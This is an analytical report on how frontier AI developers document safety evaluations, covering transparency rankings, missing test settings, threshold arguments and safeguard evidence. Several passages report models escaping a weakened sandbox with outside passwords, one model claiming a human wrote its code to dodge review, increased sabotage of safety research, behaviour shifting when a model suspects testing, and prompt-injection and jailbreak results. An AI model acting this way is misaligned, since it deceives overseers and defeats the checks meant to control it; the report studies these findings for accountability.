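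Developers that publish a model's weights may still disclose little about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30. Outsiders can download such a model and run new tests on it, but they cannot learn from the weights which tests the developer ran or what it concluded.

Companies seem to have little reason to disclose more. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, placed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may demand more documentation than the average chatbot user does. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, and it finished in the middle group.

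### Why xAI scores 14 on one scale and about 80 on another

xAI received 14 out of 100 from Wan and colleagues and about 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas* in the same year. The Atlas drew on an earlier edition of the Index and on the documentation rules in the European Union's AI Act, but the two scoring methods otherwise differ in almost every respect.

| | Wan and colleagues | Mamirov and colleagues |
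|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's disclosures about its flagship model | Public documentation of individual models |
| Data, computing and other inputs | 34 of 100 indicators | 20% of the score |
| Safety tests and critical risks | Some of the indicators on the model itself | 45% of the score |
| Basis for credit | The disclosure satisfies a written definition | The information is "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" |
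| Scorers | Researchers, after an exchange with the company | Three language models, by majority vote |
| Score for xAI | 14 of 100 | About 80% |

The choice of subjects explains part of the gap. A company that says little about its training data, computing power and effects on society loses far more points in the Index than in the Atlas. It does well in the Atlas if it writes at length about jailbreaks, cyber risk and weapons. Mamirov and colleagues chose the Atlas's weights so that gaps in safety information would stand out.

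How much a developer must disclose to earn credit probably matters just as much. For the Index, a company must name the five main sources of each kind of data it acquires, and a general reference to "public data" would not be enough. In the Atlas, a program searches the web for material on each topic, such as jailbreaks, and language models rate how fully that material covers the topic. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. The Atlas has no separate entry for the number of test questions, the elicitation or a human baseline, so a developer could score well without publishing most of the details required by the STREAM standard.

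The two groups may also have looked at different documents. Stanford HAI said that xAI shared no information about the risks of its models or its steps to reduce them. Yet Mamirov and colleagues described documentation for Grok 4.1, an xAI model, that dealt mainly with refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk (the risk that knowledge with peaceful uses will help someone cause harm). Wan and colleagues had finalized their scores before October 2025, and xAI released Grok 4.1 that November, so the company may have published more in the meantime.

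Anthropic's scores show a gap too, with about 80% in the Atlas but a place in the Index's middle group. The Atlas is the better guide to whether xAI publishes anything about safety, while the Index is better on how open the company is about its business as a whole. Neither score helps much with checking a safety result, because both count many other things and neither assesses tests individually.

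The Atlas is more useful for showing which safety topics developers neglect. Documentation of deceptive behaviour was worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available. They lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety. Most of these models came from less prominent developers, so the totals do not show that the leading companies had the same gaps.

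### What three detailed reports left out

Reed and colleagues examined method more directly by comparing individual tests against STREAM. They used the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time, so their results reflect the industry's better reporting. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

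For most of the tests, two researchers independently recorded whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and noted the passages that supported their judgement. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Before finalizing the results, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. Because time was short, only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report, but all three discussed it.

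OpenAI's o3 report met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risks. The Claude report met 11 of 23 on its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met five of 19. OpenAI's two results show that a company may document one test more fully than another in the same report, so judging the whole report by its best section would overstate how much it discloses.

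Reed and colleagues also considered a hypothetical report that combined the best treatment of each criterion from the three reports. It would satisfy eight of the 23 criteria fully and another eight partly. Each company could therefore improve considerably by copying the others, often by adding only the number of questions or the human scores from a test's original paper. No report satisfied the remaining seven criteria even partly. The researchers highlight three of these: a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

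A sample question seems the easiest to supply. OpenAI had already published partly redacted questions in a 2024 study of biological threats.

Elicitation is harder to disclose, because a full description could help attackers or give away commercially valuable techniques. OpenAI's o3 report describes evaluations as a lower bound on what a model might do. Without details of the elicitation, readers cannot estimate how far the model's real abilities might exceed that bound, and they could be above a danger threshold even if the measured results are below it.

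Two of the companies had partly worked out which results would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance for its own use, and Anthropic publishes a threshold for each test. However, Anthropic did not explain how results on several tests would combine into a different verdict. If a model passed the threshold on four of eight tests, for example, a reader could not tell from the published thresholds whether to treat this as a warning or as reassurance.

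Developers could reply that they have to weigh all the evidence together, and that expert judgement is better than a fixed rule while the science is so new. Reed and colleagues accept much of this. They ask only that a company publish in advance which results would suggest a higher risk than expected, and they would let it revise its interpretation afterwards. This seems a fair compromise, because a company that changed its mind would have to explain why but would not have to follow a rule it no longer believed in.

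The reports on Gemini, o3 and Claude all included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which makes it a good case for comparing them. The Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals. A reader needs both to judge whether a model beat the experts by more than chance.

This is also the test on which o3 appeared no better than o1 until SecureBio tried both models in its harder format and found a nine-point gain. OpenAI had used an early version with slightly different questions, so the easier format may not be the only reason its scores showed no gain.

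The study covers only three reports, one type of test and one area of risk, and reports on cyberattacks might have different gaps. Its three authors also helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some of their judgements. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and launch documents have grown a great deal since, so the 2025 counts may no longer hold.

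### Missing settings

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked many more results but looked for much less information about each. Their database combines results from leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs, and in June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For ordinary tests, they looked for only two settings, the *temperature* (which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words) and the maximum output length. A model may fail a problem it could have solved if it reaches the length limit partway through.

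At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For agent tests, the researchers also looked for the test plan and the limits on the agent's work, and no result included either. Even a result published with every setting on their list could be hard to reproduce, because the list omits hardware, which can affect scores.

The database had 213 results for GPT-5, for example, from 19 organisations, and 202 of those results lacked at least one of the two settings. Only 27 of the 213 came from OpenAI, so other organisations were responsible for at least 175 of the 202 incomplete ones.

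Some of these gaps may also not be omissions. OpenAI's programming interface has generally not accepted a temperature setting for its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and the standard version of GPT-5 is one of them. Testers who used it could not choose a temperature, although it would have helped to say so, but they could set the output limit. The figure of 202 covers both settings, so it probably overstates the number of real omissions for GPT-5. The correction would be small in the database as a whole, because the output limit alone was missing for 95.6% of combinations, and temperature for 93.9%.

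Developers still disclosed less than third parties when both had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. In the 180 such cases, third parties gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers gave none.

These percentages describe what was entered in the database, which does not always match what the tester published. If a developer mentioned a setting in an appendix and nobody transferred it, the result would count as incomplete. Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that their collection does not include every public result. The zero for developers may therefore be too low, although it fits the Transparency Index's finding that companies publish too little for others to reproduce their tests. Klyman worked on both projects, so the two research teams were not entirely separate.

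Another of the study's headline figures is that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, such as its purpose, scoring and known limitations. This seems to reflect gaps in the database more than poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators. The database takes much of this information from descriptions that another project generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had received one. Among the benchmarks for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%.

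Missing test settings matter because scores for the same model can differ widely. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Different organisations had scored the same model on the same measure in 181 groups of results, and their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of these. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some differences on small tests may be random.

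Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and their results ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Chance cannot explain the whole gap, because with 500 questions the margin of error around the lower score is only about three points. The testers most likely used different settings, but readers cannot confirm this unless the testers published them.

On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models. Readers could tell whether they did if both organisations had stated the exact version.

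## Do the published results support the safety conclusions drawn from them?

A developer could publish every question, setting and score from a test and still draw the wrong conclusion. To support a safety claim with a score, the developer needs an argument with five parts: a threat, a test that is relevant to the threat, a threshold fixed before testing, a result, and a reason why the result means the risk is acceptable. If a part is missing, the claim may still be true, but readers cannot derive it from the results.

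Suppose a developer worries that its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It tests whether the model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, because novices often get stuck on such mistakes. It decides beforehand that a score below that of trained virologists would be reassuring, since a novice with an adviser less skilled than an expert would probably fail. If the virologists score 45% and the model 30%, the developer has a complete argument for reassurance, though others may dispute it. If the model scores 55%, that argument no longer applies. The developer must then either concede the danger or offer a new reason for reassurance, such as that growing the virus takes manual skills that written advice cannot teach.

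*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines whether an outsider could follow the steps from test to claim in eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Parts of the argument were often hard to find. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk "medium" because of its score for persuasion, while the other categories scored lower, so the overall label does not show what the risk was. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but a separate report contains the definitions of those levels and the reasons for the verdict.

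### Stein-Perlman's critique of the 2025 reports

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had mostly failed to justify their claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Many of the scores looked high, and the companies rarely explained why they found them reassuring.

OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, meaning that scores could hardly rise further. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The scores do not prove that o3 could already give such help, because passing a test of knowledge is easier than making a weapon.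 But they give little reason to think that it could not, and OpenAI offered no other reason for its conclusion.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help consistently or completely with the hardest stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but published results from only six multiple-choice tests. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than a human expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. The first position is hard to defend because the model beat experts on three of the six tests in the comparison by Reed and colleagues. The second would need evidence that expert-level answers do not help an attacker much.

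Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It published thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests determined its conclusions. One of these tests was LAB-Bench, a set of questions on biological research. For an earlier model, Anthropic had written that it no longer considered LAB-Bench valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that its models scored below the LAB-Bench threshold but did not mention this concern.

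The arguments on cyberattacks had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking exercises, yet its Deep Research agent solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never said what share would be sufficient. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten. Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to fit its claim, but it also gave no threshold.

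Stein-Perlman also doubted that the companies had drawn out their models' full abilities. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next. METR had obtained 0.51 from the older version, and the difference between its result and Anthropic's was ten times the difference between the two versions. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

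He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples, because companies published too little for a systematic study. They show that poor elicitation occurred but not how common it was. A defender of the companies could also argue that high scores are weaker evidence of danger than they seem, because most tests last no more than a few hours, while a weapons project takes months and requires a model to remember and learn from earlier failures. That may well be right, and it would justify high thresholds, but it would also mean that the tests measure real danger poorly, whether scores are high or low. A developer that relied on this defence would therefore need other evidence for its safety claim.

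### From missing capabilities to safeguards

The claims had changed by May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections called ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could not rule this out. Samadi considers this the clearest reasoning in the eight documents. Most developers mention uncertainty as a caveat at the end, whereas Anthropic used it to decide which safeguards to apply.

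In a follow-up later in 2025, Stein-Perlman reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in conceding that their most powerful models might help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. A developer that concedes this can no longer use low scores to argue that its model is safe. It has to show that its safeguards stop dangerous answers even when people try to get round them, that they are switched on for everyone who might misuse the model, and that nobody can steal the weights, since a thief could run the model without the developer's classifiers.

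The four companies supplied very different amounts of this evidence. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan for their classifiers and decent evidence that the classifiers resisted attack. Google DeepMind did not even say in its report that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers. xAI wrote that its models refused almost all harmful requests, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that one of them did not refuse direct questions about making sarin, a nerve agent. He acknowledged that xAI might have made its filters narrow on purpose.

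He found the evidence on theft weaker. OpenAI gave no substantive details of its security. Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals, but its standard excluded insiders who had or could request access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic added this exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard.

Safeguards can also fail in ways that no test of the classifiers will reveal. For example, Constantin reported that Anthropic had left its biological filters off for 133 million contractor chats. A company can accurately measure how well a filter works and still be wrong about how many conversations pass through it. Evidence for a claim about safeguards therefore has to include records from real use, which appear only after the launch document is published.

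Meta's report on its Muse Spark model sets out the newer kind of argument in full. According to Samadi, Meta judged that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology probably put it in a high-risk category before safeguards, and that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level in Meta's own AI app. This conclusion applies only when people use the model through Meta's app, because the safeguards are part of the app. A year earlier, Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber risks but published no results.

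### Results with and without safeguards

A model that has harmful capabilities but refuses to help becomes dangerous when somebody finds a way round the refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues therefore argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (July 2025) that developers should report both what a model can do without safeguards and how it behaves with them. Most companies at the time reported only one of the two.

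Researchers tested four models from 2024. They first measured each model's knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
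| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look equally safe in the right-hand column, but o1 knew far more chemistry, so a successful jailbreak or a theft of its weights would probably do more harm. GPT-4o complied with half the requests and o1 with fewer than one in seven, a difference the middle column doesn't show. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so their chemistry score is a rough substitute for a real capability test. They also chose their danger thresholds arbitrarily.

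Anthropic has since made the comparison easier by releasing one model under two names. In the June 2026 card, it used either Mythos 5, which lacks the extra safeguards, or Fable 5, which has them, depending on the purpose of each test, and said it would state which it had used. For the 5.1 versions, it put both in one table. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the older fallback model, so a safeguard test has to cover that model as well as the classifiers.

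Counts of blocked requests are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic considered the safeguards just as robust. The classifiers may be blocking fewer harmless requests, or they may be missing more dangerous ones. Only tests with requests known to be dangerous can show which explanation is right.

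Some results carry over between the two versions because they share the same weights. At the June launch, Anthropic inferred from its tests of Mythos 5 that Fable 5 would show a similarly low level of misaligned behaviour. This inference is reasonable for the model's own tendencies but less certain for the product, in which another model answers some requests. The June card also includes a separate investigation of Fable with its safeguards on.

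### One conclusion in the Claude Mythos 5.2 card

The conclusion about the automation of AI research in the November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is unusually easy to follow because its threshold is a number. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The threat is that each generation would arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check whether it was safe. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its internal AI development.

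In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR had more information than the public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the additional material, which included five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

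In the June card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was well below the level of its human engineers and gave five examples of the model's failings. In one, the model tried to avoid a second review by claiming that a human had written its code. These examples show that the model was unreliable, but they don't show how much it sped up research. By July, the formal tests of autonomous work no longer helped, because models scored near the maximum on all of them. In *Claude Opus 5*, a blog post on the July card, thezvi complained that Anthropic was going on "vibes".

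By November the main published measurement was a trend line. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one index, adapted from one by the research institute Epoch AI, and plots its models by date. It then divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. The estimates rose quickly over successive cards. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives them as at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. The figure in the Mythos 5.2 card was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28.

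Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. thezvi, who quotes the card at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that an interval that includes 2 cannot rule out a factor of 2. Anthropic fitted the trend 100 times, and the ratio reached 2 or more in 32 of those fits. Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought that the company already seemed to have crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the policy and of a METR investigation inside Anthropic.

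Anthropic's conclusion is easier to defend if one counts only the acceleration that AI caused, since the threshold concerns AI's contribution. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Progress at 1.88 times the old rate is an increase of 0.88, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation at the top of Anthropic's interval gives just over 2. On these figures, the model was probably below the threshold, but not by a safe margin, and METR considers its 80% estimate very uncertain.

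Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to verify. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. But automating more kinds of research could speed up progress further. METR's best guess was that progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

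METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate Anthropic's research. Full automation is a second and much harder way to meet the threshold, so this finding does not show whether AI had doubled the rate of progress.

On 10 November, the day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in the filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects the specified acceleration, and Anthropic said it had relied on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This does not strictly contradict the card, whose verdict concerned one model. But the policy's requirements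 also depend on expectations, so the statement to investors is the more important one.

Anthropic treated uncertainty differently in 2025. When it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, it acted as if the model had crossed it. Under that rule, an interval from 1.62 to 2.28 would have been enough reason to treat Mythos 5.2 as having reached the AI research threshold.

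### Opinions in place of measurements

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and it cited METR's finding that programmers tend to overestimate such gains. By October the average in informal polls on the company's Slack was about 12 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

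METR regarded the October polls as very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. If half the work of improving a model becomes 12 times faster and the other half does not change, overall progress is only about 1.8 times as fast. Staff could therefore be right about their own work while the company remained below its threshold. The polls still provide an early warning that something has changed, but they do not measure the company's overall rate of progress, which is what the threshold limits.

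The threshold for new kinds of biological weapons, CB-2, has no such number, so assessing it relies more on opinion. In one exercise for the Mythos 5.2 card, small teams used the model to write research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

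These answers are informed guesses about what people would have achieved without the model. A human uplift study with a comparison group would measure this directly. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. Stein-Perlman asked the same question about the 2025 tests. If the estimate for the next model is 25 working days, readers will not know whether that is too many.

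### Conclusions by comparison with earlier models

Anthropic now releases models so often that it bases many of its conclusions on comparisons with earlier models. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model showed no worrying new traits and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very little alignment risk. This approach saves work and is often sound, but any mistake in the earlier conclusion carries over to the new one.

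For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged that the model's greater abilities weakened the support for three of the eight claims in its August case on misalignment. It kept its conclusion because it thought the model was still not good enough at acting covertly to invalidate the first of these claims, and that the remaining support for the other two was more than sufficient. thezvi accepts this for now but worries that a company could dismiss each small change in turn until the original argument no longer holds. A rule for how much weakening is acceptable would reduce this risk.

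Verbal ratings make the comparisons harder to follow. In the summary of its June card, Anthropic wrote that the alignment risk of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "remains" low. In July it described its assessment of Fable 5's risk as "very low". When Anthropic announced in September that it had raised its risk rating from very low to low, a reader who had seen only the June summary would not have known that the rating had changed.

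A comparison between models also assumes that both behaved naturally in the test. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment). Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop could reflect much better behaviour, but some of it may have come from Mythos 5.2 suspecting that it was in a test, which it and Fable 5.2 did more often than any other recent Claude model.

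cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined how the card deals with this problem. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that it had recognised a test and that this had influenced a choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without one, readers cannot correct the scores. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict, and says that it also relies on monitoring during training, internal use and outside testers.

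### Simula's analysis of the June 2026 card

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a study by the safety centre of Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documents and did not test the models, which were unavailable at the time because a US export order had led Anthropic to shut both down worldwide. Michael Riegler led the full study, which Simula's *CAISS reports* lists as *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*.

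The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these results depended on Anthropic's internal test software, private methods, very large amounts of computing power, or settings that customers cannot select. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with publishing more than either company about contamination and how its models compared with competitors'. However, they noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

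The most serious criticism from Simula's researchers is about safety results that got worse. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic included in the card, found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The researchers also found that the model had got worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and at responding to people at risk of self-harm. They concluded that Anthropic had disclosed these regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and they saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

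The card's own summary supports this to different degrees. Anthropic openly acknowledged there that the model's responses on self-harm had regressed in some ways, and said that new instructions in its Claude app had largely dealt with the problem. Those instructions would not protect people who use the model through another company's product.

On prompt injection, the summary highlights the best result so far on one outside benchmark. It also mentions that the model scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on other tests of resistance to attack. The model therefore did worse than one of them, but few readers would notice a regression in that wording.

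The criticism is strongest for the sabotage of safety research. The summary omits the sevenfold increase and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. How alarming the increase is depends on the starting point, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. But even the smaller rise would bear directly on whether Anthropic can trust its own tests, so the increase belongs in the summary.

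Simula's researchers also objected to a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling users. This appears to be the original version of a measure against using Claude to develop rival AI models. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic changed the measure so that an older model takes over instead, and its apps now notify the user when this happens.

### The developers' case

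Developers can reply that no single test settles these questions. A model may do well on a written biology test and fail to plan a workable experiment, as in the CB-2 exercise, so a rule based only on the test would give the wrong answer. A threshold also becomes meaningless if its test stops distinguishing between models, as Anthropic's tests of autonomous research did within months. Even thezvi, who complains most about "vibes", thinks they usually lead Anthropic to good decisions.

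The companies also publish many results that reflect badly on them. Outsiders would not have known about many of the failings in Anthropic's cards if the company had left them out. Anthropic printed the UK institute's finding about sabotage, admitted that its judgement on CB-2 had become much less clear, and gave METR confidential material for a review that turned out to be unfavourable. If such disclosures led only to criticism, companies would have good reason to disclose less. A fair reader should therefore give a company credit for publishing an unfavourable result, even one that is hard to find, while still asking why the summary left it out.

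Secrecy is the hardest part of the case to assess. Anthropic gave METR data on unreleased models and let it interview researchers for the investigation METR published on 5 November. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful from the public version. METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it would like. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

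His argument is plausible for the causes of the speed-up, because competitors would want to know them. It does not apply to the rule for deciding when an estimate that might be above 2 counts as below 2, because publishing that rule would tell competitors nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

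## Who reads these documents, and what can each reader use?

Checking an argument like Anthropic's on the automation of AI research takes hours and some specialist knowledge. Most people who open a launch document want to know something narrower, such as whether a chatbot can safely read their email. Google wrote for both kinds of reader when it made its Gemini 4 Argon model generally available in October 2026. The model card has 14 pages and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed both on his blog as thezvi.

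Google DeepMind deliberately separates its model cards from its safety reports. Its *Model cards* page describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews", and the company sends readers who want full results to the safety reports. It had already split its documents this way in November 2025, with the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A few months earlier, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) referred readers to a technical report and compared such reports to academic papers.

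### How long the documents have become

Anthropic publishes one system card per release and puts nearly everything in it. Willison noticed in May 2025 that the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was almost three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A year later, the Opus 4.7 card was 232 pages long, according to 4o4-ai, a site that summarises AI news.

| Document | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
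| GPT-4 technical report, with system card | March 2023 | 98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card | February 2025 | Just over 40 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 system card | May 2025 | 120 |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card | Spring 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 system card | Spring 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card | June 2026 | 319 |
| Gemini 4 Argon model card | October 2026 | 14 |
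| Gemini 4 Argon safety and security report | October 2026 | 217 |

At three minutes a page, the June 2026 card would take about 16 hours to read, Google's safety report about 11 hours, and Google's model card about 40 minutes. Readers also have less time before the next model arrives. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that Google announced Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after Argon became widely available.

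With a single card, a reader who doubts a sentence in the summary can look up the evidence in the same file. Google splits the material between two documents, so someone who finds only its model card may not realise that there are another 217 pages. However, a customer with one practical question has to find the few relevant pages among the 319 in Anthropic's single card.

### Members of the public and journalists

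Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, or to worry about it, needs to know what could go wrong, how likely it is and whether the risk has grown since the last model. The model card is short enough to read, but most people will get this information from the news. Journalists therefore have to decide which results matter, often within hours.

Journalists can ask an expert to assess a model card. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) centers on an AI governance expert's criticism of the model card, which Google published weeks after releasing the model. The expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Readers learned from the article that information was missing, which they could hardly have worked out from the card itself.

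Press coverage of Argon relied more on what Google had chosen to present. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach to safety in a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. *Gemini 4 Argon*, on the Italian site Punto Informatico, described the protections: the model refuses requests for biological weapons, three layers of checks guard against jailbreaks, and another tool watches for misbehaviour. All of this is useful, but it omits the fact that Google could not rule out that the model, without its safeguards, was approaching thresholds for severe harm. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* concentrated on benchmark scores and concluded that Google seemed to have taken the lead.

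News coverage can drop the qualifications from an evaluation result, as happened with one on prompt injection. Google wrote in the summary of its safety report that Argon resisted such attacks "in most test scenarios". Punto Informatico reported that the model follows hidden instructions in only 0.7% of cases. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives the same figure as Argon's result on one test, the Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Without the test's name, readers could take 0.7% for the model's failure rate in ordinary use. It is the rate for one collection of attacks, and someone who studies a particular company's email assistant may well invent more effective ones.

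Hindustan Times presented Carbon's scores on three cybersecurity tests as a ranking against rival models. Help Net Security gave the same scores but added that Google had run the tests without guardrails. A reader who saw only the ranking might assume that the scores apply to the product on sale.

### Businesses choosing a model

Google's model cards most directly address businesses, which have to decide whether a model is good enough for a particular job and what might go wrong if they use it. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind hoped that more detail on training data and intended uses would give developers "deeper insights" and help them build on the model responsibly.

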